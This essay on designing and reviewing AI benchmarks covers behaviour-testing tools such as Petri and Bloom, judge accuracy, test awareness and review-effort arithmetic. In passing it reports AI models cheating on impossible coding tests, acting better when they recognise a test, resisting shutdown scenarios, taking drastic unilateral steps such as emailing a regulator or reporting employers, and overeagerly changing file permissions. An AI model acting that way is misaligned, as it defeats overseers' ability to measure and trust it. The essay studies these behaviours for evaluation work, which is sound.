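Reviewers can usually settle a dispute about an answer key by solving the problem, consulting a source or running the code. Developers also want to know before release whether a model flatters its users, deceives them or resists shutdown. Those methods help much less with tests of such behaviour, because often nobody can prove which response is right. Suppose a user says they can talk to their dog by telepathy, and the model asks what the dog has told them. One reader might think the model is encouraging a delusion, and another that it is being polite before raising doubts. Who is right depends on how the test defines the behaviour.

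An item that tests behaviour consists of a scenario, a definition of the behaviour and a grader, usually a judging model. The definition replaces the answer key. The item is sound if the scenario gives a model a real opportunity to show the behaviour and the grader detects it when it occurs.

When either condition fails, the result can be misleadingly good. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives an example from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Some of the company's models scored exactly 0, which means no bias. But the models hadn't answered the questions at all, which came to light only after one of BBQ's developers asked whether they had.

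Comparing models' results is also less useful for finding faulty items in tests of behaviour. If strong models fail a mathematics item that weak ones pass, its answer key is probably wrong. In a test of flattery, the same pattern may only mean that the stronger models flatter more.

### Where model-written behaviour tests began

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022) showed that a language model could write items that test behaviour in bulk. Given a short description of a trait, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree or disagree with. A second model filtered out statements that didn't clearly fit their label. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. By late 2023, Anthropic could generate in minutes tests that would take people days or months to write, but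 it still relied on people to verify the items.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) re-examined 24,500 multiple-choice questions from the 2022 release, about a third of them written by people. One question asks the model whether it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. The model replies with a single letter, and picking the option to start today counts as seeking power.

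Some items had answer choices but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. In a few cases, the choices contained hints such as "CORRECT" or "PICK THIS". In two categories, on seeking power and seeking wealth, the whole answer key was reversed. Crowdworkers are very unlikely to have agreed with 90% of a reversed key, so the reversal may have happened after their check.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A reversed answer key in one of the two sets could explain most of this gap. If every question has two choices, correcting the key would change 88% to 12%, or 25% to 75%. Either correction would reduce the gap from 63 points to 13.

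The choice of topics also affects the results. Haiku's results on the two sets differed by an average of 23 points across all 16 categories, and GPT-3.5's by 14. These gaps shrank to 2 or 3 points when a newer model wrote fresh questions on the topics that people had chosen. Two sets of questions can therefore measure different things under the same name even if neither contains errors.

Even without a provably correct answer key, a researcher can check whether an item can detect the behaviour. The 2024 study did this by asking a model for the most power-seeking answer it could give, and then the least. An item that gets the same answer both times can't distinguish a power-seeking model from a modest one. Many self-awareness items did badly on the equivalent check. Their alternative answer was often a claim such as loving spicy food, which models wouldn't make even when asked to.

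The 2022 results also didn't hold for every developer's models. Perez and colleagues had found that a base model strongly preferred answers that matched the user's stated opinion. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports little or no such preference in OpenAI's base models on one of the same tests. The models may really differ, so this doesn't show that the items were faulty.

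### From questions to simulated conversations

A multiple-choice item only shows what a model says it would do. The model might choose the modest answer and act differently when it has tools and a task. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which puts the model in a simulated situation instead.

A person writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation to set up and the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor plans the test, invents a user and writes that user's messages. If the tested model calls a tool, for example to read an email, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judging model then scores each conversation on several kinds of behaviour, so that people can find and read the most worrying conversations. The first release had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried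 on 14 models.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that needs only a description of the behaviour and, optionally, some example conversations. It works in four stages:

1. A model works out what the behaviour is and how it could show itself.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model.
3. It plays the user and the tools until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
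4. A judging model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

Petri is meant for discovering unexpected behaviour, and Bloom for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues produced benchmarks for four behaviours in a few days. One covers delusions like the one about the telepathic dog. They ran all four benchmarks on 16 models.

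The two tools have since merged. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026. In the new version of Bloom, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model turns the description into seed instructions and a scoring guide. People can edit the generated scenarios before Petri runs the conversations. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri now has more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions, and the judge has to cite the messages that support each score. The citations make it easier for a person to check a score without reading 30 turns of conversation.

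When models fill every role, a low score can have several causes. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed the tested model to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about 6 points higher than the same model without those instructions when most models played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. Someone who had used only GPT-5 as the user might have concluded that the tested model barely showed the behaviour.

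### How closely do judging models agree with people?

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both correlations are probably higher because the team had earlier worked on the judge's instructions, focusing on these two models' mistakes.

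With 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.93. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, or three to four each, so the correlation is weak evidence about how well the judge recognises any particular behaviour.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. Suppose a person scores five conversations 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge scores each one 2 points higher. The rank correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate is 20% by the person's scores and 60% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked agreement at low, medium and high scores. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often at the two extremes, and the few large disagreements had no common cause.

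They also tested the whole system on models instructed to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and hid these instructions from the judge. For each behaviour, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. The scores clearly separated the two for every behaviour except self-promotion. When the team read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

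This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour when it is present, but the test was fairly easy. The planted instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, so the model was acting out the definition the judge was checking against. A model that flatters without being instructed to may do so in ways the description doesn't mention.

Anthropic's announcement of Petri did not report how well its judge agreed with people. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) later labelled 65 Petri conversations by hand to choose a judge for one dimension, whether the tested model showed awareness of the test. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all dimensions together. Because a judge had already flagged all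 65 conversations for such awareness, the comparison can reveal false alarms but not how many cases the judges miss.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. An unrealistic scenario is therefore a faulty item, even if the judge scores the conversation perfectly. Like other faulty items, unrealistic scenarios can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A behaves badly in 10% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and model B in 6%, and neither behaves badly when it recognises a test. If A recognises 60% of the scenarios and B recognises 10%, A behaves badly in 4% of all scenarios (10% of the remaining 40%) and B in 5.4%, so A wrongly appears safer. Unlike a wrong answer key, this fault depends on the model, so a scenario can be sound for one model and faulty for its successor.

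Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of Petri conversations. But a model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses a measure called the realism win rate. A judging model reads a test conversation and a real one, and picks the one that looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so the rate should be about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart.

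Researchers have raised this rate in several ways. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), tool descriptions and code. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the tested model criticise each action the auditor planned, so that the auditor could make it more realistic. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off a real coding session partway and had the auditor continue it.

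| Change | Scenarios | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Coding tasks with a test that no honest solution can pass | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Rewritten seed instruction, with real materials before and after (Kissane and colleagues) | A model learns of its coming shutdown and can prevent it | Near 0% | 19.3% |
| Criticism of the auditor's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | 149 of Petri's seed instructions | 10% | 26% |
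| The same, Claude Opus 4.8 (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | The same | 2% | 7% |
| Continuing a real session (Lim and Neo) | Three coding situations | 29% | 42% |

The studies used different judges and different real conversations, so rates can't be compared across rows. *Measuring eval awareness* argues that the measure is fragile in general, though its tests covered only two judging models and two kinds of scenario.

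The last row may overstate the auditor's success. The result looks nearly perfect because the real sessions scored only 43%, but the judge read the whole conversation, including the real part, and the auditor added at most three exchanges. A judge could easily prefer a transcript for its long, authentic beginning and overlook an artificial ending. The 90 conversations in the comparison also came from only ten real sessions. Better evidence is that the tested models seldom voiced suspicion. A scan flagged 5 of all 900 continued sessions as possible cases, compared with 1 of 100 real ones.

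Some clues are hard to remove because they are part of what the item tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, from clues in the task, such as unusual access to secrets. The auditor can correct an inconsistent result, but a test of how a model handles secrets has to give the model access to them. Similarly, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural user messages didn't make whole conversations more convincing, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still took an odd course. The judge in Kissane and colleagues' study was suspicious even of real conversations if they involved harmful requests.

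Making a scenario more realistic can also stop it from testing the intended behaviour. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seed instructions by hand and added a filter that sends implausible actions back to the auditor. These changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. They also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that some models had missed the opportunity. A low score is then weak evidence of what the model would do if it noticed.

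Ahlqvist and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.5. Its criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and its conversations drifted furthest from their seed instructions.

It is still unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible coding tests about as often after Kissane and colleagues made them more realistic. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, the score for worrying behaviour rose for three models on the realistic versions and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic versions usually offered someone to contact, so its score may have fallen more because the situation changed than because it responded differently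 to being tested.

### What people still have to do

Testing a behaviour requires deciding what counts as an instance of it. Lim and Neo studied overeagerness, in which a coding agent goes beyond what the user wants. In one of their scenarios, the agent has to edit a read-only file to build a feature. Making the file writable could be overeager, or it could be what the user would expect. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against changing the file's permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so completely, while Kimi K3 still did sometimes. The version with the rule is the better item for detecting disobedience, because the agent no longer has to guess what the user would allow.

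A precise definition also makes the judge's work easier. Lim and Neo's judge for this scenario only had to decide whether the agent had tried to make the protected file writable or change its content another way. A judge can largely decide that from the record of the agent's commands, much as one can check an answer key by running code.

The choice of scenarios can affect scores more than the choice of model. On Lim and Neo's general scale of overeagerness, from 1 to 10, each model's average varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points between scenarios. Within a scenario, the models never differed by more than 0.43. Each of the three models was the worst in a different scenario, so a benchmark with only one of those scenarios would have given a misleading ranking. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the largely arbitrary number of seed instructions that could bring out each behaviour.

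Models can help write the seed instructions. *AlphaPetri* reports that machine-written ones did as well as human ones in a small pilot. But people still have to decide which situations are worth testing, and often how to make them believable. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that someone often has to describe a setting in detail by hand to make it realistic and coherent, and tries to automate that work.

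Reading the conversations shows whether a scenario tests what its author intended. In Anthropic's first Petri study, some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing, and some did so even when the company was only putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic found this by changing one element of the scenario at a time, which is a useful check on any behavioural item. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story. Even if a judge counts each attempt correctly, the count may therefore not show that the models were trying to prevent harm.

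Bloom puts most of the hands-on work before the full run, when researchers generate a few sample conversations, read them and adjust the settings. That is also a good time to score some of the conversations by hand and compare those scores with the judge's. A team testing a new behaviour can't rely on the 0.86 from Bloom's original sample, and would need to repeat the comparison if it changed the judging model.

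## How much human effort is enough?

Zhang and colleagues report that DSEval-Kaggle, which has 31 problem sets and 396 items, took 20 hours of human work. That is about 39 minutes per set, or 3 minutes per item. GPT-4 also processed 2.32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of prompts and generated 187,000 tokens of output. The prompts were 12 times as long as the output, probably because they included example sets and descriptions of the data.

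The first sets took much longer than the average. Reviewers spent about an hour revising an early sketch and another hour on the full draft, but only 20 to 30 minutes per set in later rounds of the outer loop. If the first five sets took two hours each and the other 26 took 20 to 30 minutes each, the total would be 19 to 23 hours, which fits the reported figure.

Better drafts probably explain part of the drop, since the prompt had gained examples and rules by then. The reviewers were also more practiced, and they may have read less closely. At 20 to 30 minutes per set, they had about two minutes per item. The experts who solved machine-written finance and machine-learning problems themselves needed 24 minutes per item. Two minutes is enough to run the code and notice a vague question, but rarely enough to write a separate solution and compare it with the answer key.

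Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the fault rate before and after revision, so their figures show how much effort the review took but not how much it improved the items. Other teams didn't measure this improvement either. For *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a set of questions about images in several languages, two annotators reviewed all 8,960 items. An automatic screen had flagged 82% of them, and the annotators eventually accepted every item, but the team didn't keep its counts of corrections. *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, reports that people rewrote 80% to 100% of the model's draft answers to open-ended questions. Some of this rewriting was to make answers more concise, so the percentage isn't a fault rate.

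A team could measure the improvement by keeping the first drafts of 60 random items and having a new reviewer check both versions without knowing which is which. At ten minutes per version, that would take 20 hours, as long as DSEval's whole review. The time required may be why so few teams do it.

### Three times cheaper, or 24 times?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that their process for DSEval took a third of the human effort of purely manual methods, such as the one used for DS-1000. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,000 data science problems adapted from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. Five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours on it, or 72 minutes per problem. By that measure, DSEval took a twenty-fourth of the effort per problem. Many of the 1,000 problems are variants of others, and if only the 451 original questions count, DSEval took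 a fifty-third of the effort.

The threefold estimate must therefore be based on something other than these totals. It implies that writing an item by hand takes about nine minutes, which could be a guess at how long DSEval's own items would have taken.

The totals also cover different work. Lai and colleagues scored candidates from a pool of 4,500 questions, rewrote the best ones, wrote tests and variants, and had at least three people review each problem. DSEval's 20 hours are for annotation, so they presumably exclude designing the file format and the grading program.

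Lai and colleagues also spent some of their time measuring how accurate their graders were. They took 70 problems, collected 40 solutions to each from Codex-002, an OpenAI model of the time, and compared the graders' verdicts with their own. Only 1.8% of the accepted solutions were wrong, and 0.5% of the rejected ones were right. The error rate was higher by problem. The graders for four problems accepted at least one wrong solution, and those for four problems rejected at least one right one. Depending on how far these two groups overlap, 6% to 11% of the sampled problems had a grader that made errors, even after three reviews. DSEval has no comparable figure, so the comparison shows that its items took much less human effort, but not that they were equally good.

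A stronger generator can also save reviewers time. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark about data recorded over time, used a program to flag doubtful items for human review. The program flagged 41.6% of the items written by the small model Qwen3-8B and 14.3% of those written by GPT-5.4. The checking model may have changed along with the generator, so a more lenient checker could explain some of the drop. But ten evaluators who didn't know which model had written each item also preferred GPT-5.4's.

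### What human direction adds

DSEval's reviewers mainly corrected drafts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied how much it helps when people direct an AI agent that builds the whole benchmark. The benchmarks test research agents, which plan and carry out scientific work. Li and colleagues compared four levels of human involvement:

1. With no feedback, the agent receives only general rules and chooses the subject itself.
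2. With coarse feedback, a person states in one sentence what the benchmark should test.
3. With detailed feedback, a person writes a full specification and selects the sources the agent may draw on.
4. At the highest level, a person also looks at the results during the run and tells the agent what to change.

The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has ten rounds to build a benchmark of ten tasks. In each round it writes or revises the tasks, their graders and the reference solutions. A program runs the reference solutions and returns the tasks for repair if any solution scores below 0.9 out of 1. Two models, Muse Spark itself and the weaker Muse Glimmer, then attempt each task once.

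Finally, five judges, all Muse Spark again, assess each version. One checks construct validity, and another checks correctness, which covers the keys, the scoring and leaked answers. The third checks feasibility, meaning that a stronger agent could solve the tasks with the material supplied. The fourth checks usefulness for real scientific work, and the fifth gives an overall verdict. A version must pass all five, and each new round starts from the hardest version that has passed so far.

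The table gives scores out of 100 on the final version of each benchmark, so a lower score means a harder benchmark. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 did not influence the agent's revisions.

| Benchmark | Human involvement | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
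| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | – | – | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | – | – | 52 | 84.4 |
| SilentTrain Bench | Detailed | 88.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 | – |
| SilentTrain Bench | Detailed, with advice during the run | 64.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 | – |

In Rebuttal Bench, an agent has to decide whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. One sentence of direction made little difference to three of the four models' scores, but the detailed specification and sources roughly halved them. In Graveyard Bench, which is about research ideas that have already failed, the detailed version was much harder for Nemotron but only 6 points harder for Claude Opus 5, so some of the difficulty may disappear with stronger models.

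SilentTrain Bench asks agents to repair bugs that make a trained model worse without causing an error message. It provides the best-controlled comparison because Li and colleagues split one run in two after the fifth round, when progress had stalled. One copy continued without human help. The other received three instructions: give the agent a job that takes hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Agents ended up scoring 24 to 35 points lower on that copy, although nobody had changed what the benchmark was meant to measure.

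These results measure difficulty, but broken tasks also lower scores. On a benchmark of ten tasks, one impossible task can lower the score by 10 points. The judges offer some protection against broken tasks. They rejected a version of Rebuttal Bench on which Muse Spark had scored only 47.4, because it failed the feasibility test. They also found answers in files that should have been neutral evidence, and a supposed book chapter that was really a website's home page. But the judges were the same model as the writer, and people didn't count the faults in the finished tasks.

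One printed example suggests that the judges may have missed a mismatch between a task and the benchmark's description. Li and colleagues say that Graveyard Bench gives an agent a neutral research goal, without naming the failed idea, and asks for ten hypotheses. The example task names the idea, which is to give farming households lockable boxes for pesticides to prevent self-poisoning. It also includes the trial in which the boxes didn't work, and a warning that a plausible mechanism doesn't outweigh a large trial with a null result. An agent can therefore pass by reading the trial, without having to avoid a failed idea on its own. The example may come from a different version of the benchmark than the description, but a person who compared the two would have noticed the difference.

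The study is also small. It included one run without feedback, and since the agent chose its own subject, the subject could explain part of the gap. The detailed level combined a specification with selected sources, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the SilentTrain result is good evidence that a few specific instructions can raise difficulty more than several extra rounds of unaided work. Correction is still needed, because a well-chosen task can have a wrong answer key.

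### A formula for planning the review

A simple formula helps to plan the correction. If a share d of the drafts is faulty, and review finds and repairs a share c of the faults, then:

fault rate after review = d × (1 − c)

In DSEval's LeetCode check, 26% of GPT-4's solutions were wrong. If a benchmark starts with that share of faulty items and reviewers find and repair 80% of them, the fault rate falls to 5.2%. If reviewers instead delete the faulty items they find, the benchmark shrinks and the rate is 6.6%. If reviewers making repairs also spoil one in a hundred sound items, the 5.2% rate rises by about 0.7 points.

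Both inputs are uncertain. The 26% comes from 38 solutions, so the true rate could be from about 13% to 43%, and it doesn't include vague questions. The 80% is an assumption, but the audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives it some support. OpenAI used agents and a researcher to find 200 broken tasks, while five engineers found 249. If the engineers were right and their list included all 200, the agents and researcher caught 80% of the broken tasks.

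Some human reviews miss many errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 100 test items of MALLS, a dataset in which GPT-4 translated English sentences into formal logic. It found that 42 of the translations were wrong, although MALLS's creators had described these items as human-checked. The original check therefore fixed at most 58% of the faulty translations, and it could have reached that figure only if all 100 drafts had been wrong.

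One way to estimate c is to plant known faults and count how many a reviewer finds, but this tends to give too high a figure. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes an automatic check on answers from a database. Its model-based tests stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the full system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers a model had actually given. If human reviewers' catch rate fell to a similar level on real faults, a benchmark with an initial fault rate of 26% would still have a rate of almost 15% after review.

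### When is a second reviewer worth the time?

A second reviewer who also catches 80% would reduce the rate from 5.2% to about 1% if the two reviewers miss faults independently. Often they won't, because some faults are hard for everyone to see.

Suppose three quarters of the faults are obvious enough that every reviewer finds them, and each reviewer has only a 20% chance of finding any of the others. A single reviewer still catches 80% overall (75% plus a fifth of the other 25%). The remaining faults are all hard ones, so a second reviewer finds only a fifth of them instead of four fifths, and the rate falls from 5.2% to 4.2%.

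SWE-bench Verified looks like a case of this. Three experts had reviewed each problem, and if each had independently caught 80% of the faults, fewer than 1% would have survived. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, but the faulty ones still make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected solutions that worked. This fault is hard to notice without a correct solution that fails the tests, and the first reviewers may not have had one. They may also have applied a looser standard than the auditors, so we can't calculate c from the audit.

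Having the second reviewer work differently from the first should help. One can solve the item from the question alone, and the other can compare the question with the grader line by line. Using different language models as extra reviewers may help too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that when 100 errors were planted in psychology papers, the errors that different models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated". But models often agree on wrong answers to exam questions, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

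A second reading is useful even when both reviewers are careful. Brunello and colleagues had two people trained in logic check each other's work. The two disagreed about whether the original translation was correct in 7% of cases in MALLS and 9% in FOLIO, a similar dataset, and settled these cases by discussion.

### What a clean sample proves

Once the review is finished, somebody can check a random sample to see whether it worked. If 60 random items contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. The reason is that if 5% of a large benchmark were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound items in a row would be:

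0.95<sup>60</sup> = 4.6%

A team needs to check about 300 items and find no faults to bring the upper bound on the fault rate down to 1%. If it checks 60 items and finds three faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

If the auditors catch only 80% of the faults, the bound from 60 clean items rises from 5% to about 6%. The sample also has to be random. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that items picked by an error-finding program give a biased estimate. When items are linked, as in DSEval, sampling whole problem sets is safer because one bad item can spoil several others. Sixty items from five sets then give less information about the benchmark than 60 unrelated ones.

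Requiring a perfect sample is a crude rule, because a benchmark with a fault rate of only 1% would fail it 45% of the time. Klie and colleagues recommend a method from factory inspection in which the team chooses an acceptable fault rate and an unacceptable one, such as 1% and 3%. Inspectors then check one item at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. In simulations on a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, this method took an average of 92 sentences to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a sample of fixed size. The reduction was smaller for a set of film reviews with an error rate of 2%. Because that rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, even the version of the method that required the fewest checks needed 462 reviews on average.

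### Every item, the flagged ones or a sample?

The formula also shows what a team gives up by reading less. If people review only the items that a program has flagged, and the program flags a share r of the faulty ones, then:

fault rate after review = d × (1 − r × c)

The table applies this to a benchmark of 400 items, about the size of DSEval-Kaggle, with d = 26%, c = 80% and 24 minutes per reading. It assumes the program flags 60% of the faulty items and half of its flags are right. The last column shows how many of the sound items a model must solve to reach the 80% limit in the earlier safety test example, first if it passes every faulty item and then if it fails them all.

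| What people read | Readings | Hours | Fault rate afterwards | Accuracy needed to score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 60 | 60 | 24 | 22.9% | 74% to impossible |
| Flagged items | 125 | 50 | 13.5% | 77% to 93% |
| Every item once | 400 | 160 | 5.2% | 79% to 84% |
| Every item twice, shared blind spots | 800 | 320 | 4.2% | 79% to 83% |
| Every item twice, independent misses | 800 | 320 | 1.0% | 80% to 81% |

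Flagging is the most efficient way to repair items. It yields about one repair per hour, twice the rate of reading everything, but leaves 54 faulty items instead of 21. Checking a sample repairs very little because its purpose is to measure.

At DSEval's pace of three minutes per item, review would take an eighth of the hours in the table. But nobody has shown that a three-minute reading catches 80% of the faults. If it caught only 40%, reading every item once would take 20 hours and still leave a fault rate of 15.6%, which is higher than the rate after a careful review of the flagged items.

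The number of faults left among the unflagged items depends heavily on the checking model. Brunello and colleagues had a model check each logical translation and propose a replacement for any it marked as faulty. The model clearly approved about half the translations, and more than 97% of those were correct. They also simulated a perfect human reviewer who started with the doubtful translations. The FOLIO dataset reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of the items, compared with 76% in random order. The MALLS dataset needed only 5%.

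Reading order explains only part of that reduction. When the model retranslated every sentence in MALLS, a reviewer working in random order needed to read 29% of them instead of 76%, because many of the new translations were already right. But on a dataset whose translations were all correct, automatic replacement made up to 5% of them worse.

The automatic checks were much less reliable in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), which translated benchmarks into South Asian languages. Native speakers reviewed every item the checks had rejected and a random 20% of those they had accepted. The speakers judged 26.9% of the sampled accepted items invalid, which the team wouldn't have known from reviewing only the rejected items. The team corrected the reviewed items, but if the other 80% of accepted items were similar and were left unchanged, about a fifth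 of all accepted items are still invalid.

### An internal test and a safety limit

A team might want to know whether new training data has improved a model, and plan to act only on a gain of 10 points or more. It can start by reviewing ten random drafts. If 26% of drafts are faulty, there is a 95% chance that the ten include at least one faulty draft, and the team can add the reviewers' comments to the prompt before reading more. Reviewing the flagged items in the next drafts then takes about 50 hours, or less if the new prompt has reduced the faults.

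If 13.5% of the items are still faulty and both versions of the model pass the same share of them, a 10-point gain on the sound items is measured as 8.7 points. The gain would disappear only if the old version passed 64 percentage points more of the faulty items than the new one. That is very unlikely unless the old version, or a closely related model, wrote the test. Spending 160 hours reading every item would therefore not be worthwhile if the test is only used to compare the two versions.

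A benchmark needs more human effort when it is used to judge whether a model has reached a safety limit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of one of the risk levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This was one reason OpenAI had people validate the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that such results still inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

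For such a test, the last column of the table matters more than the hours. If people review only the flagged items, a model might have to solve 93% of the sound items to reach a limit of 80%, so the safeguards could come far too late. Two full reviews by people who work in different ways, plus an audit of 60 random items by a third person, would take about 344 hours at the pace in the table. That is nearly nine weeks of work for one expert, but less than a third of the time DS-1000 took.

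Beyond that point, more review helps little. With 400 items, the choice of items alone gives a score near 80% a margin of error of about 4 points, while a fault rate of 1% can move the score by less than one point. The team would gain more by writing new items.

The limit can also allow for the faults that remain. If an audit has put the fault rate at 5% or less, a model that solves 80% of the sound items will score at least 0.95 × 80% = 76%, even if it fails every faulty one. Setting the limit at 76% therefore protects against faulty items delaying safeguards, but some models will trigger the safeguards early. If no items are faulty, a model that solves only 76% of them will reach the limit.
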